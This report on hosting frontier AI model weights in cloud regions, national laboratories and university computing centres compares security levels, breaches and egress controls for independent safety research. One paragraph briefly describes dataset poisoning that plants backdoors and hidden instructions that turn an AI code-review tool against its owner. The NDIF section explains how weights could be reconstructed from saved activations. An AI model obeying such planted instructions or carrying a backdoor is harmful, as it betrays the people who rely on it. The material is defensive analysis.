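**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and it is as useful to a thief as the original. The Foundation for American Innovation judged that existing standards do too little to control access to checkpoints or protect them from alteration, and it recommends treating the places that store them as highly privileged systems. Researchers create more checkpoints whenever they fine-tune a deposited model. Twenty fine-tuned copies of the 2 TB model would take up 40 TB, and each would be a complete model, some without safety training. Cloud storage makes the problem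 a little worse because its selling points include backup and replication between sites, which the host would have to switch off for anything that contains weights.

**The management network.** Each server contains a separate computer that lets an administrator restart the server, update its firmware or take control of it when its main system is down. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who reaches these controllers, or the software that manages the network, can spread across a cluster. It recommends giving them the strictest protection in the data center. In a rented region the provider owns them, so the depositor can only ask how they are secured.

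**Outbound bandwidth.** Clouds are designed to provide fast connections, which conflicts with the egress limit discussed earlier. AWS advertises high-bandwidth dedicated lines into its Secret region. At 10 Gbit/s, the 2 TB model could be copied out in about 27 minutes. A tenant can write software rules to restrict traffic, but an attacker who takes over the tenant's administrator account could change them. The limit therefore has to be in hardware, which only the provider can install and which neither a FedRAMP High nor an IL6 authorization requires. The Foundation for American Innovation says the usual monitoring tools may not keep up with traffic inside an AI cluster. This is less serious at the outer edge of a deposit, where traffic should be small enough to check.

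**Hardware supply chain.** NIST's catalog includes controls on suppliers, but a handful of companies make the chips, network cards and firmware for AI clusters, so even a large buyer has little power to demand changes. Thiergart and colleagues would require an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, inspection for counterfeits and tampering, and the same rules for suppliers' suppliers. They also advise engaging with chip makers years ahead. A company that rents machines by the hour cannot do this and depends on what the cloud provider has negotiated.

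Researchers bring in datasets, prompts and code, any of which could carry an attack. A poisoned dataset could plant a backdoor, and hidden instructions could make an AI code-review tool act against its owner. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks and, where necessary, human review. They concede that the best available detectors do not stop a sophisticated attacker. A conventional review checks for malicious software but not for text that is dangerous only to a language model.

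IL6 is stronger than FedRAMP High on some points that the technical list leaves out. Cleared staff run the region, and classified facilities pay attention to the radio signals that computers emit. The Foundation for American Innovation says civilian standards rarely address these signals adequately. It is still unclear how much of SL5 an IL6 region already satisfies, because Thiergart and colleagues have left the control-by-control comparison to a later version. Their first draft shows where they think a classified baseline needs strengthening, but a region that meets IL6 may already have some of the measures in it.

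NIST has begun to fill the gap with its draft Special Publication 800-239, which analyzes the security of AI data centers by comparing them with high-performance computing. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists threats in the draft that older standards hardly mention, including weaknesses in accelerators, tampered firmware, data corruption that triggers no error message, and other tenants on the same machines. The draft recommends hardware-based checks on a machine's software, confidential computing (which keeps data protected while a chip works on it) and human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into service. It treats security as the shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, though most of its measures fall to operators.

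The omissions from the draft of NIST SP 800-239 matter to a depositor as much as its contents. It leaves out buildings, power and cooling, staff and the hardware supply chain, which NIST intends to cover separately. The draft is also voluntary, and comments on it closed only on September 25, 2026. NIST publications often end up in federal contracts later, as its control catalog did. For now, no assessor can certify a provider's claim to follow SP 800-239.

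### The operators' record

In the best-documented failure of a large cloud operator, hackers whom Microsoft and US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to forge login tokens and read the email of senior officials at the State and Commerce Departments. They broke into Exchange Online, which carries unclassified email, and did not reach a classified region. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had not been able to determine how the hackers took the key. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

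The hackers' key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw let them use it to open organizations' mailboxes. Even a tenant that had set up its own account perfectly could have had its mail stolen. A depositor of model weights should therefore ask whether a government region shares any login or key system with the provider's commercial cloud.

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, and some lacked the skill to recognize a harmful one. Microsoft used this arrangement to meet a rule that only US citizens and permanent residents may handle the data. The systems held sensitive unclassified information, at IL4 and IL5. Microsoft at first replied that it followed government requirements and that its overseas engineers had no direct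 access to customers' data. Within days it said that China-based teams would no longer support the department's cloud. ProPublica did not show that anyone had stolen data this way, but the practice went on for years in regions with valid authorizations and would have given a state attacker the kind of opening a depositor worries about.

Both cases involve Microsoft, but this is only weak evidence that its rivals are safer, because providers largely decide what the public learns. In a brief on cloud security for AI, the Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, reports that providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their own services when customers have nothing to fix. The review board had recommended that they disclose them all. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish the critical flaws, which are a small part of the total. The Atlantic Council also criticizes how Oracle communicated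 about a security incident in 2025. The government dissolved the review board in early 2025, so no comparable body would investigate the next large breach.

This limits what authorization can catch. Scanners look for flaws on public lists, chiefly the National Vulnerability Database, which held 339,010 entries in March 2026. If a provider never publishes a flaw in its own service, the scan will not find it. Flaws in shared AI software are sometimes made public. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that lets isolated programs use NVIDIA's chips. A malicious program could use the flaw to break out of its isolation and reach the machine beneath. The Atlantic Council notes that a flaw like this exposes customers whichever cloud they use. It is a particular worry for a deposit, where researchers would bring their own programs.

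No similar breach of a classified cloud region is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since the government would have good reason to keep one secret.

### FedRAMP High and IL6 on the SL scale

Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues assign a security level to FedRAMP High or IL6, so the ratings below are this report's own judgment. They apply to a competent host that has not added special protections for weights.

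| Environment | Probable level (judgment) | What chiefly holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High region | SL3 | Open to the internet, and exposed to unpublished flaws in the provider's own systems |
| IL5 region | SL3, with better control of staff | Much the same, since AWS meets both ratings in one region |
| IL6 region | Between SL3 and SL4 | No physical egress limit, and no protection made for weights in use |
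| Top Secret region | SL4 is plausible | Too little public information, and the same lack of measures for weights |

FedRAMP High plausibly belongs at SL3 because its strict access rules, logging and background checks deal well with criminals and most single insiders. It probably falls short of SL4 because leading state-backed groups regularly find unknown flaws and steal credentials, and the 2023 intrusion succeeded against one of the largest cloud operators. RAND's SL4 benchmarks also require much more than FedRAMP High does.

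Attackers can't reach an IL6 region over the internet, which state-backed groups probably use for most of their ordinary operations. That alone could reasonably justify an SL4 rating, but separation and clearances have failed before. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from the military's Secret network and carried them out on a disc. Model weights are larger than those documents but would fit on one modern drive. A host in an IL6 region could get close to SL4 by adding two-person control, signed code and a hardware limit on outgoing data, if the cloud operator agreed to install the limit.

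A FedRAMP High region would not be enough for the year-old trillion-weight model described earlier. An IL6 region with those additions would be a serious candidate once an agency agreed to sponsor the work. A nonprofit could store an older model, one that freely downloadable models already match, in a FedRAMP High region without waiting for a sponsor, as long as an independent assessor had first examined the system the nonprofit built there.

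## National laboratories: classified machines and open-science machines

The three US laboratories that work on nuclear weapons already have the classified networks, guards and cleared staff that a safety nonprofit would struggle to rent. One of them, Los Alamos in New Mexico, has run a closed model on its own supercomputer since 2025, the closest precedent for depositing weights on a government machine. A depositor still needs to ask which machine a laboratory would use, because a classified computer and an open-science one at the same laboratory would protect weights very differently.

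### Two kinds of machine

Los Alamos National Laboratory has both classified and open-science machines. Its Crossroads supercomputer simulates nuclear weapons, while Chicoma handles open science, according to the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). HPE and Nvidia are building a new machine for each purpose. Mission will replace Crossroads and run "exclusively in the classified space", the laboratory says. Vision will serve unclassified AI and open-science research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Both will use the same generation of Nvidia chips, so the hardware would feel similar to a researcher, but they will have different networks and different authorized users.

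The classified machines exist because the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992 and now relies on simulation to check that the remaining ones still work. Lawrence Livermore in California does this on El Capitan, the world's second-ranked supercomputer in November 2026. Sandia keeps machines on Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Among other things, they simulate how a hypersonic nuclear weapon would move through the atmosphere, according to Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026).

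Open-science machines are mostly at other laboratories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee has Frontier and Lux, which opened to scientific users in November 2026 (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*). Thousands of researchers use NERSC, the computing center at Lawrence Berkeley in California (ExecutiveGov, *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI*). Idaho National Laboratory's computing facility takes users from industry, universities and government, and its program is free for researchers (The Vanguard USA, *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*).

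A company can also be a major user of an open-science machine. AMD, which makes Lux's chips, gets about half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server for one hour). The other half goes to the Energy Department's AI program. Weights stored on Lux would therefore be on the same computer as AMD's own work.

| Machine | Laboratory | Contractor running the laboratory | Network | Main users |
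|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads, later Mission | Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Classified | The three weapons laboratories |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Classified since 2025 | The three weapons laboratories |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Classified | The three weapons laboratories |
| Frontier and Lux | Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | Unclassified | Outside scientists, with AMD on Lux |
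| Aurora | Argonne | UChicago Argonne | Unclassified | Outside scientists |
| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | University of California | Unclassified | Researchers funded by the Energy Department |
| Arco | Idaho | Battelle Energy Alliance | Unclassified | Industry, universities and agencies |

### Who is answerable, and under which rules

The Energy Department owns the laboratories and most of their computers, and one of its branches, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), supervises Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In a deposit, either the department or the laboratory could be the host, and the contractor could be the operator. The agreement should name whichever of them can actually order a copy deleted.

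The most important rules for the weapons machines come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act treats information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment someone creates it, without a decision by an official. Users need a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The department can investigate and fine a contractor that mishandles classified information.

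A company's weights are not Restricted Data, so the strictest penalties at a weapons laboratory, which protect nuclear secrets, would not obviously apply to an employee who was careless with the model. A deposit agreement would need its own penalties. If someone fine-tuned the model on weapons data, the government would probably treat the new weights as Restricted Data, and the depositor might never get that copy back. The simplest safeguard is to use separate copies of the model for safety research and for work with weapons data.

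Open-science machines are subject to the general federal law on information security. The department chooses controls for each system from the NIST catalog also used for the cloud ratings, and its own officials accept the remaining risk. Export-control law also applies. Users who get free time generally agree to publish their results, which suits most safety researchers. But the department has little reason to apply the High baseline to a machine built for publishable work by thousands of outside users, so a depositor should ask which baseline it applied.

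### Venado

Venado opened at Los Alamos in April 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine a processor and an AI accelerator. Scientists used it in its first year for unclassified work on materials, disease and the power grid, although the laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network.

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado for researchers from the three weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft, its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, but does not specify Microsoft's tasks. OpenAI also said that its own cleared researchers would review uses of the model in nuclear security and advise on safety. OpenAI thus expected to keep some say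 over how researchers used its model after delivery.

That May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox report on a visit to the laboratory. Carrying the weights by hand kept them off every network between the company and the laboratory, but updating the model the same way would require another guarded trip.

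Sources disagree about when Venado joined the classified network. In mid-May 2025 the laboratory described the move as under way. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on August 28 that it had happened "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August. Laskey, in *At LANL AI Is The Future*, reports that the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, told a town hall on December 3 that the machine "is being moved". The move may have happened in stages, or the December wording may be imprecise.

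The o3 weights may have arrived before the machine's move to the classified network was complete. Vox reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and that weapons work began only after August. If so, the weights could have spent up to three months on a machine not yet on that network. Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so the weights were probably never exposed the way they would be on an ordinary server. Still, a depositor should insist that the host finish isolating the machine before the weights arrive.

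Los Alamos announced in late August that o3 was running on Venado. The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on" the model.

The move also cut off a number of unclassified projects that had been running on Venado. Vox expected Vision, the unclassified successor, and Mission in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) said that July that the two would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Mission will come first, according to ExecutiveGov, which would put Vision in 2028. Outside researchers using a laboratory machine could therefore lose access when the government needs it for something else, and have no replacement for two or three years.

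### What Venado shows about a deposit

OpenAI was willing to let the weights of a closed model run on Venado, a machine that the government owns and a contractor operates. This removes a common doubt about whether a leading developer would agree to such a deposit. Other deposits could follow the same arrangement, with hand delivery of the weights and a cleared team from the developer that stays involved. OpenAI and Los Alamos have not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell who may copy or delete the files, or what happens to them when the agreement ends.

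The case provides much less evidence about independent research. The users work for three government laboratories, and they use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. Nothing public suggests that they can read its activations or fine-tune it. The laboratory also did not take the model to study its risks. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that he could not recall ever discussing the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues.

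Los Alamos National Laboratory has done safety research with OpenAI, including a year-long project on how bioscientists can use AI systems safely, which the laboratory describes as a partnership. The laboratory's own scientists did this work with OpenAI, which developed the model they were studying. An independent group would need an arrangement in which neither OpenAI nor the laboratory chose the questions, and Venado provides no example of one.

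Computing capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) lists 96 GB of memory for a Grace Hopper chip and 280 GB for the newer Rubin chip. The 2 TB model from the earlier example would need at least 21 of Venado's Grace Hopper chips, less than 1% of the total, or eight of Mission's Rubin chips. Starlight, one part of Mission, will link 72 Rubin chips with about 20 TB of memory between them, enough to hold the original model and several fine-tuned copies at once and leave room for the experiments.

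Starlight is also the part that Los Alamos designed for running frontier models, and the laboratory's June 2026 schedule had it arriving that November. The rest of Mission follows in September 2027, and classified production starts in March 2028. Outside researchers might be able to use the machine during testing, before the weapons scientists depend on it, but this is speculation. The laboratory's plans for that period concern its own codes.

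### The weapons laboratories' cloud

Weapons laboratories also buy computing from the companies described in the previous section. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data, built with AWS. It was the first to receive what NNSA calls enterprise authorization for such data, which presumably means one approval for the whole organization instead of a separate one at each site. The environment connects laboratories and weapons plants across the country so that designers and manufacturers can use the same engineering, simulation and data-analysis tools.

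This blurs the choice between a cloud and a laboratory. A developer that signs an agreement with Los Alamos might assume that its weights will sit in the laboratory's own building, as o3's did, when they could end up on Amazon's machines. The agreement should name the building as well as the host. If the weights do go to the cloud, the depositor faces the gaps in cloud security discussed earlier, and the laboratory's guards and fences do not protect the machines.

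An existing Defense Department authorization probably would not have been enough for Restricted Data, which has its own legal basis and is subject to the Energy Department's own decisions. This distinction matters less for model weights. NNSA approved the environment for nuclear secrets, and there is no public sign that the environment has an egress limit, signed researcher code or any other measure designed for a model. The environment also exists to serve the weapons program, so an outside safety group would need NNSA to adopt its project.

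The first AI work in the new cloud will be for the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Energy Department in charge. The mission's main goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Mason said at the December town hall that AI would propose hypotheses and scientists would test them using the laboratories' computers and instruments, feeding the results back into the system. Vox reports a budget of $320 million.

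The Genesis Mission brings laboratories the chips that a deposit would need, with Lux as its first major new machine. It also sets the purpose of much of that capacity. Scientific American counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the 26 that the department published. Testing whether a frontier model hides dangerous behavior is not a natural fit for a program about scientific productivity, though one could argue that laboratories should understand the models they are about to rely on. A developer considering a laboratory should ask for a written allocation of chips, because the laboratory may be less willing to share the machine once the program's own projects need it.

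### The laboratories' security record

Hackers have broken into the laboratories' unclassified systems more than once. In April 2011, Oak Ridge cut its internet connection after a phishing email let intruders in. Laboratory managers told reporters that the attackers had taken only a small amount of data and that the classified network was not involved. No detailed public investigation is available to check their account.

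The most recent known case is from July 2025, when hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting such flaws since July 7, Exchange Monitor reported. Energy Department press secretary Ben Dietderich confirmed that the attack began affecting the department on July 18, "including the NNSA", according to Cyber Daily. The department told Reuters that the hackers had reached "a very small number of systems" and that its heavy use of Microsoft's cloud had limited the damage, The Jerusalem Post reported. The flaw was in the version of SharePoint that organizations run on their own servers, which fits that explanation.

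The department did not publicly say which networks the affected systems belonged to. They were probably on the internet-facing side, since the attackers had to reach the SharePoint servers over a network. The reassurance that the hackers took no classified information came from an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025), who said only that none was "known" to be compromised. For a depositor, the incident is mainly evidence about open-science machines and the office systems around them. State-backed groups got into the agency that oversees US nuclear weapons during a mass campaign, without any special effort against the laboratories.

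An isolated network does not prevent mistakes by the people who use it. In September 2025 the Department of Energy's enforcement office told the contractor that runs the Nevada nuclear site that it would investigate the handling of classified information on unapproved computers at a branch laboratory in Santa Barbara, California (*Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC*, 2025). The notice opened an investigation and did not establish a violation. An employee could make the same kind of error with model weights by saving a fine-tuned copy to an ordinary server. The notice also counts slightly in the laboratories' favor, because it shows that someone outside the contractor was checking.

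Weapons laboratories are also unusually thorough in destroying old hardware. When Livermore retired its classified Sierra supercomputer in October 2025, staff had its processors and circuit boards shredded and its flash memory ground to powder, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. This should reassure a depositor who worries about leftover copies. However, a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts only three to five years, so a long deposit would have to move to a new machine at least once.

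Laboratory machines have no official ratings on RAND's scale, so the ratings here are judgments. An ordinary open-science machine is probably around SL2, with some SL3 protections. Its users run their own programs on shared hardware, many sign in from abroad or from poorly protected university computers, and an attacker can start from one stolen password. It would suit a model no more capable than those anyone can already download. A classified machine is probably between SL3 and SL4, about the same as an IL6 cloud region. The laboratory's guards and long experience defending against spies strengthen its security, but Venado's users are spread across three laboratories, and nothing public suggests that the weights have their own enclave.

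A laboratory might also do better with something between the two. It could disconnect part of an unclassified machine from the rest and keep it in a guarded building for one project. OpenCHAMI, the software Los Alamos now uses to manage most of its production computers, would help because it lets staff quickly change the operating system on some of a cluster's servers. But a single system that manages more than 11,000 servers is also an attractive target, so the isolated part would need its own copy of the software and its own administrators.

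### Whether weapons work nearby raises the stakes

Putting a company's model in a weapons laboratory could change how governments react to an attempt to steal it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, written by a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this risk. Weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the work around them does not. If AI companies share those less protected systems, a hacker who wants only a company's model might also come across information related to nuclear weapons. US officials might interpret the theft as preparation to attack the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary industrial espionage.

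CSIS thinks this might deter some attackers because the possible retaliation is worse. A misunderstanding with the others could escalate dangerously, and they would look for weaker targets, such as partner companies and shared cloud accounts.

The SharePoint campaign is a partial test of the deterrence claim. Microsoft attributed it to Chinese groups, and it reached NNSA, but no US retaliation is publicly known. The hackers were exploiting a flaw wherever they found it and may not have known or cared that one of the victims oversaw nuclear weapons. Officials seem to have interpreted it the same way. This weakens the prediction that any intrusion near the weapons program will provoke an outsized response, but it is only one case, and the attackers apparently did not obtain the secrets, so it cannot settle the question.

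The ambiguity that worries CSIS, over whether an intruder is attacking the nuclear weapons program, also depends on the machine. An intruder on Venado would already be inside a classified weapons network, so US officials would have every reason to treat the intrusion as an attack on the weapons program, whatever the intruder wanted. They would have little reason to do so on Frontier at Oak Ridge, which outside scientists use for publishable research. The uncertain cases would involve an unclassified machine at a weapons laboratory, such as Vision, especially if it shared administrators or login systems with the classified side. Separate administrators and login systems would reduce the risk of both misreading and theft.

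The argument about weaker targets is the most useful part for a depositor. CSIS notes that OpenAI has reported breaches of its systems by people looking for details of its models. A thief who wanted o3 in 2025 would probably have found the company an easier target than the classified network at Los Alamos. If so, the second copy added little to the risk of theft. But a copy on a laboratory's open-science machine could easily become the one that thieves go after.

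## University computing centers: shared machines and protected enclaves

University supercomputers work much like the national laboratories' open-science machines, but they have smaller staffs and no guarded site around them. Some universities also run a separate enclave for defense or medical research. The enclave is a much better place for model weights, so a depositor needs to know which of the two a university is offering.

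### How a shared machine works

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024), NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-223, divides a supercomputer into four zones. A researcher, who may work at another university, signs in to a login node, a server in the access zone that many people use at once. The researcher uploads data, compiles a program and submits it as a job. A scheduler in the management zone queues the job and starts it in the computing zone when enough machines are free. The program writes its results to the data storage zone, a large file system that all the computing machines can read.

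Each part of this design helps science, and each makes it harder to guard a single valuable file:

| Feature | What researchers gain | Problem for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remote users from many institutions | Easy collaboration | A password stolen at any of them can let an attacker in |
| Shared login nodes | Quick access for everyone | Users can see one another's commands and jobs |
| Users' own programs | New methods without waiting for approval | A thief's program looks like anyone else's |
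| Fast transfer machines, often with no ordinary firewall in the path | Terabytes moved in hours | Copying out 2 TB of weights looks routine |
| Jobs that run for days | Long calculations finish | Staff delay security updates to avoid interrupting them |
| One file system for all machines | Data available to every job | One break-in can expose everyone's files |

The shared file system is probably the most serious weakness. Guo and colleagues warn that the operating system's permissions, which record who may open each file, are often the only barrier between users. Root, the administrator account, can ignore these permissions. Depending on the configuration, an attacker who gains root access on one machine may have it on all of them.

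Encryption gives weights on a shared machine only limited protection. Encrypting the whole file system protects against stolen disks but does not separate one user from another. Giving each user a separate key provides that separation and can even keep administrators out of the stored files. But the AI chips need decrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the machine can wait until a job loads them.

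Universities have good reason to accept these risks, because researchers will publish most of the data anyway and can rerun failed jobs. Hosting a frontier model would raise the risk for everyone on the machine, because it would attract thieves who had no interest in the other projects.

### The 2020 intrusions

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe using credentials stolen from legitimate users, often SSH keys, which are files that let a user connect without typing a password. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany and elsewhere, they used a backdoor to gain full administrative (root) access, collected every password and key they could find, and tried the unprotected keys on other systems, according to Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*. RWTH Aachen, a German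 university that escaped the attack, lists Jülich, Stuttgart and the Leibniz center among the victims. James Davenport, the mathematician who led the response at the University of Bath, said in a 2026 talk, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, that the attack probably reached Britain through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. EGI (2020), a European federation of research computing centers, reported cryptocurrency mining software "in some instances", but Buchmüller and colleagues say investigators found only the backdoor on most systems. Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage, and says the university community still does not know which flaw the intruders exploited.

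The intruders would have had plenty of time to steal model weights. Bath treated its machine as at risk from May 3 and took it offline on May 13. In those ten days, the intruders could have copied the 2 TB model from the earlier example over a connection of about 19 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

After the attack, centers focused on securing logins. Within six weeks, Karlsruhe had built a system that requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and manages SSH keys centrally. An ordinary key now works only for an hour after a two-factor login and expires after six months. Keys for automated programs last a month, allow only one approved command and work only from a few network addresses. Queen Mary University of London began requiring both a password and a key, according to its user instructions. Other centers took longer. RWTH Aachen IT Center's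 *Cluster security* (2024) announced that a second factor would become mandatory that January, more than three years after the attack.

These changes make a stolen key much less useful, but they do little about the second half of the attack, in which someone already signed in gains root access. Bath's new system has duplicate login servers, which should let staff update one while the other keeps running. Davenport still thinks updates need rethinking, although he believes defenders did not know about this flaw, so faster updates would not have closed it.

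### Enclaves for controlled data

An enclave avoids much of this by giving sensitive projects their own login servers, storage and computing machines. Only named users can enter, and staff control what comes in and out. The separate storage matters most because, as Guo and colleagues warn, an attacker whose machine can connect to a supercomputer's file system has complete control of the data there. An enclave that shares the main cluster's storage would therefore keep much of the cluster's risk.

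Universities usually build enclaves because a sponsor requires them. NIST's SP 800-171 applies to organizations outside the federal government that hold controlled unclassified information, the kind of data that IL4 covers in a cloud. Its second revision lists 110 requirements, including screening staff, requiring a second factor at login, keeping logs, encrypting the data, blocking network traffic that is not expressly allowed and wiping old disks. NIST derived the list from its moderate baseline, which is less strict than the High baseline behind FedRAMP High.

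For years, defense contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check them. It has three levels:

| CMMC level | What the organization must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The organization itself, every year |
| 2 | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The organization or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
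| 3 | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department, every three years |

The Defense Department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and scheduled wider use of outside assessors from November 2026. Only Level 3 is aimed specifically at state-backed groups. It draws on SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter skilled, well-funded attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Level 2 deals mainly with ordinary criminals and careless handling of information, though its controls also hinder state-backed groups.

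A developer's own weights are not controlled unclassified information, so the depositor would have to write these requirements into the agreement. If a university already has a certificate, the depositor should check that the assessment covered the machines that would hold the weights, because a certificate may cover only part of a campus.

NIST has also adapted its controls to supercomputers in an overlay, SP 800-234, and published the final version in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The final version starts from the moderate baseline and adjusts 60 controls. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), sets out the adjustments, though NIST may have changed some before finalizing them.

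Several security measures would help protect deposited model weights. Users need a second factor to log in, and administrators reach the management zone by a separate path. Staff also clear an AI chip's memory before the next user gets it, because that user's job could otherwise read parts of a model left behind by the previous one.

Other adjustments relax a control to keep the machine fast or useful. Guo and colleagues accept that a list of approved programs may be impractical when users write their own, and that encrypting traffic inside the machine may not be feasible. When the volume of logs has to be reduced, they give the lowest priority to the computing and storage zones, where the weights would be. They also suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic at the boundary so that the original can flow at full speed. An inspector might then notice the theft of a model only after much of it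 had left, whereas an egress limit slows the theft. These adjustments are reasonable for a machine that serves many scientists, and the draft says that operators can add stricter rules. It also suggests that a system with several separate tenants may need its own overlay.

Purdue University's Weber cluster and the University of Florida's HiPerGator-RV are working examples of enclaves. Weber is for export-controlled research and projects that must follow SP 800-171. HiPerGator-RV is the restricted part of Florida's HiPerGator supercomputer, and Erik Deumens of Florida worked on both NIST documents. A depositor needs to know how many AI chips are inside the enclave, which a university's headline figures may not show. HiPerGator as a whole gained 1,120 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, but the restricted part is a separate system. Holding the 2 TB model would take at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory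 each, which means four eight-chip servers, and experiments would need more memory. Four servers are a small share of a large university cluster but could be most of an enclave built for medical records.

No official body has rated these systems on RAND's scale. A shared university machine is probably SL2 at best, and an enclave that meets SP 800-171 is probably between SL2 and SL3. An enclave at CMMC Level 3 might reach SL3 or a little above. None of these standards requires a hardware egress limit, signed researcher code or two people present for sensitive operations, so a university would have to add them to approach SL4.

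### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the closest thing universities have to a working service for white-box research on large models. The National Science Foundation funds it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University develops it with the team behind Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Researchers send experiments to a model that NDIF runs, so they never hold the weights.

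Researchers write these experiments in NNsight, an addition to a widely used programming library. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau 2024) describes the process. On an ordinary laptop, a researcher writes a short program that names the model, gives it a prompt and specifies what to do at a particular layer, such as recording its activations or replacing them with other values. Researchers can also compute gradients and fine-tune. NNsight turns the program into a plan and sends it to NDIF, which schedules it alongside other people's requests, runs the researcher's steps between the model's own and sends back only the values the researcher chose to save. This arrangement suits an egress limit because the model runs on the service and only the saved values leave it.

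NDIF serves open models. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* showed four: Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Anyone can download these, so a thief would gain nothing by breaking in to steal them. NDIF hosts the largest models because few academics can run them. Bau puts the practical limit at about 100 billion weights, beyond which the hardware and engineering become too much for most university groups.

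Bau always meant the design to extend to closed models. He proposed contracts that forbid taking the weights, hosts that do not compete with the developers, and an egress limit low enough that stealing the weights would require all users' combined bandwidth for months or years.

The limit has to cover all outgoing data, because blocking requests for the weights themselves would not stop researchers from working them out from activations. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights, each of which multiplies its input activations to produce its output. A matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs contains 100 million weights, and a researcher who saves the inputs and outputs for 10,000 suitably varied tokens can solve for all of them, apart from rounding errors. The saved values take up 400 MB, twice the size of the matrix at 2 bytes per weight. A limit of 100 kbit/s still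 works, because sending 400 MB would take about nine hours and a trillion-weight model contains the equivalent of 10,000 such matrices, so copying all of them this way would take about ten years.

NDIF would need other changes too:

- The service would have to run on machines that hold nothing else. Delta is a shared research system with the weaknesses described above.
- Researchers' steps would need strict isolation from the model's files and from other users' requests. A flaw in NNsight would otherwise expose the weights to anyone who could send an experiment.
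- Staff would have to check who each user is, and review unusual experiments before they run.

A depositor could use NNsight without choosing a university. It could run on a laboratory's machine or in a classified cloud region, and researchers who had learned it on open models would already know how to use it there. A developer could also run it on its own servers, without depositing the weights.

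### Isambard-AI and the NAIRR pilot

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a useful test of how secure an open university machine can be. It has 5,448 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, about twice as many as Venado, so the 2 TB model would take up less than half a percent of its memory. The British government funded it for open research, but it must also support the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the government body that tests frontier models. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the machine's design, states that the machine's security should protect against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage".

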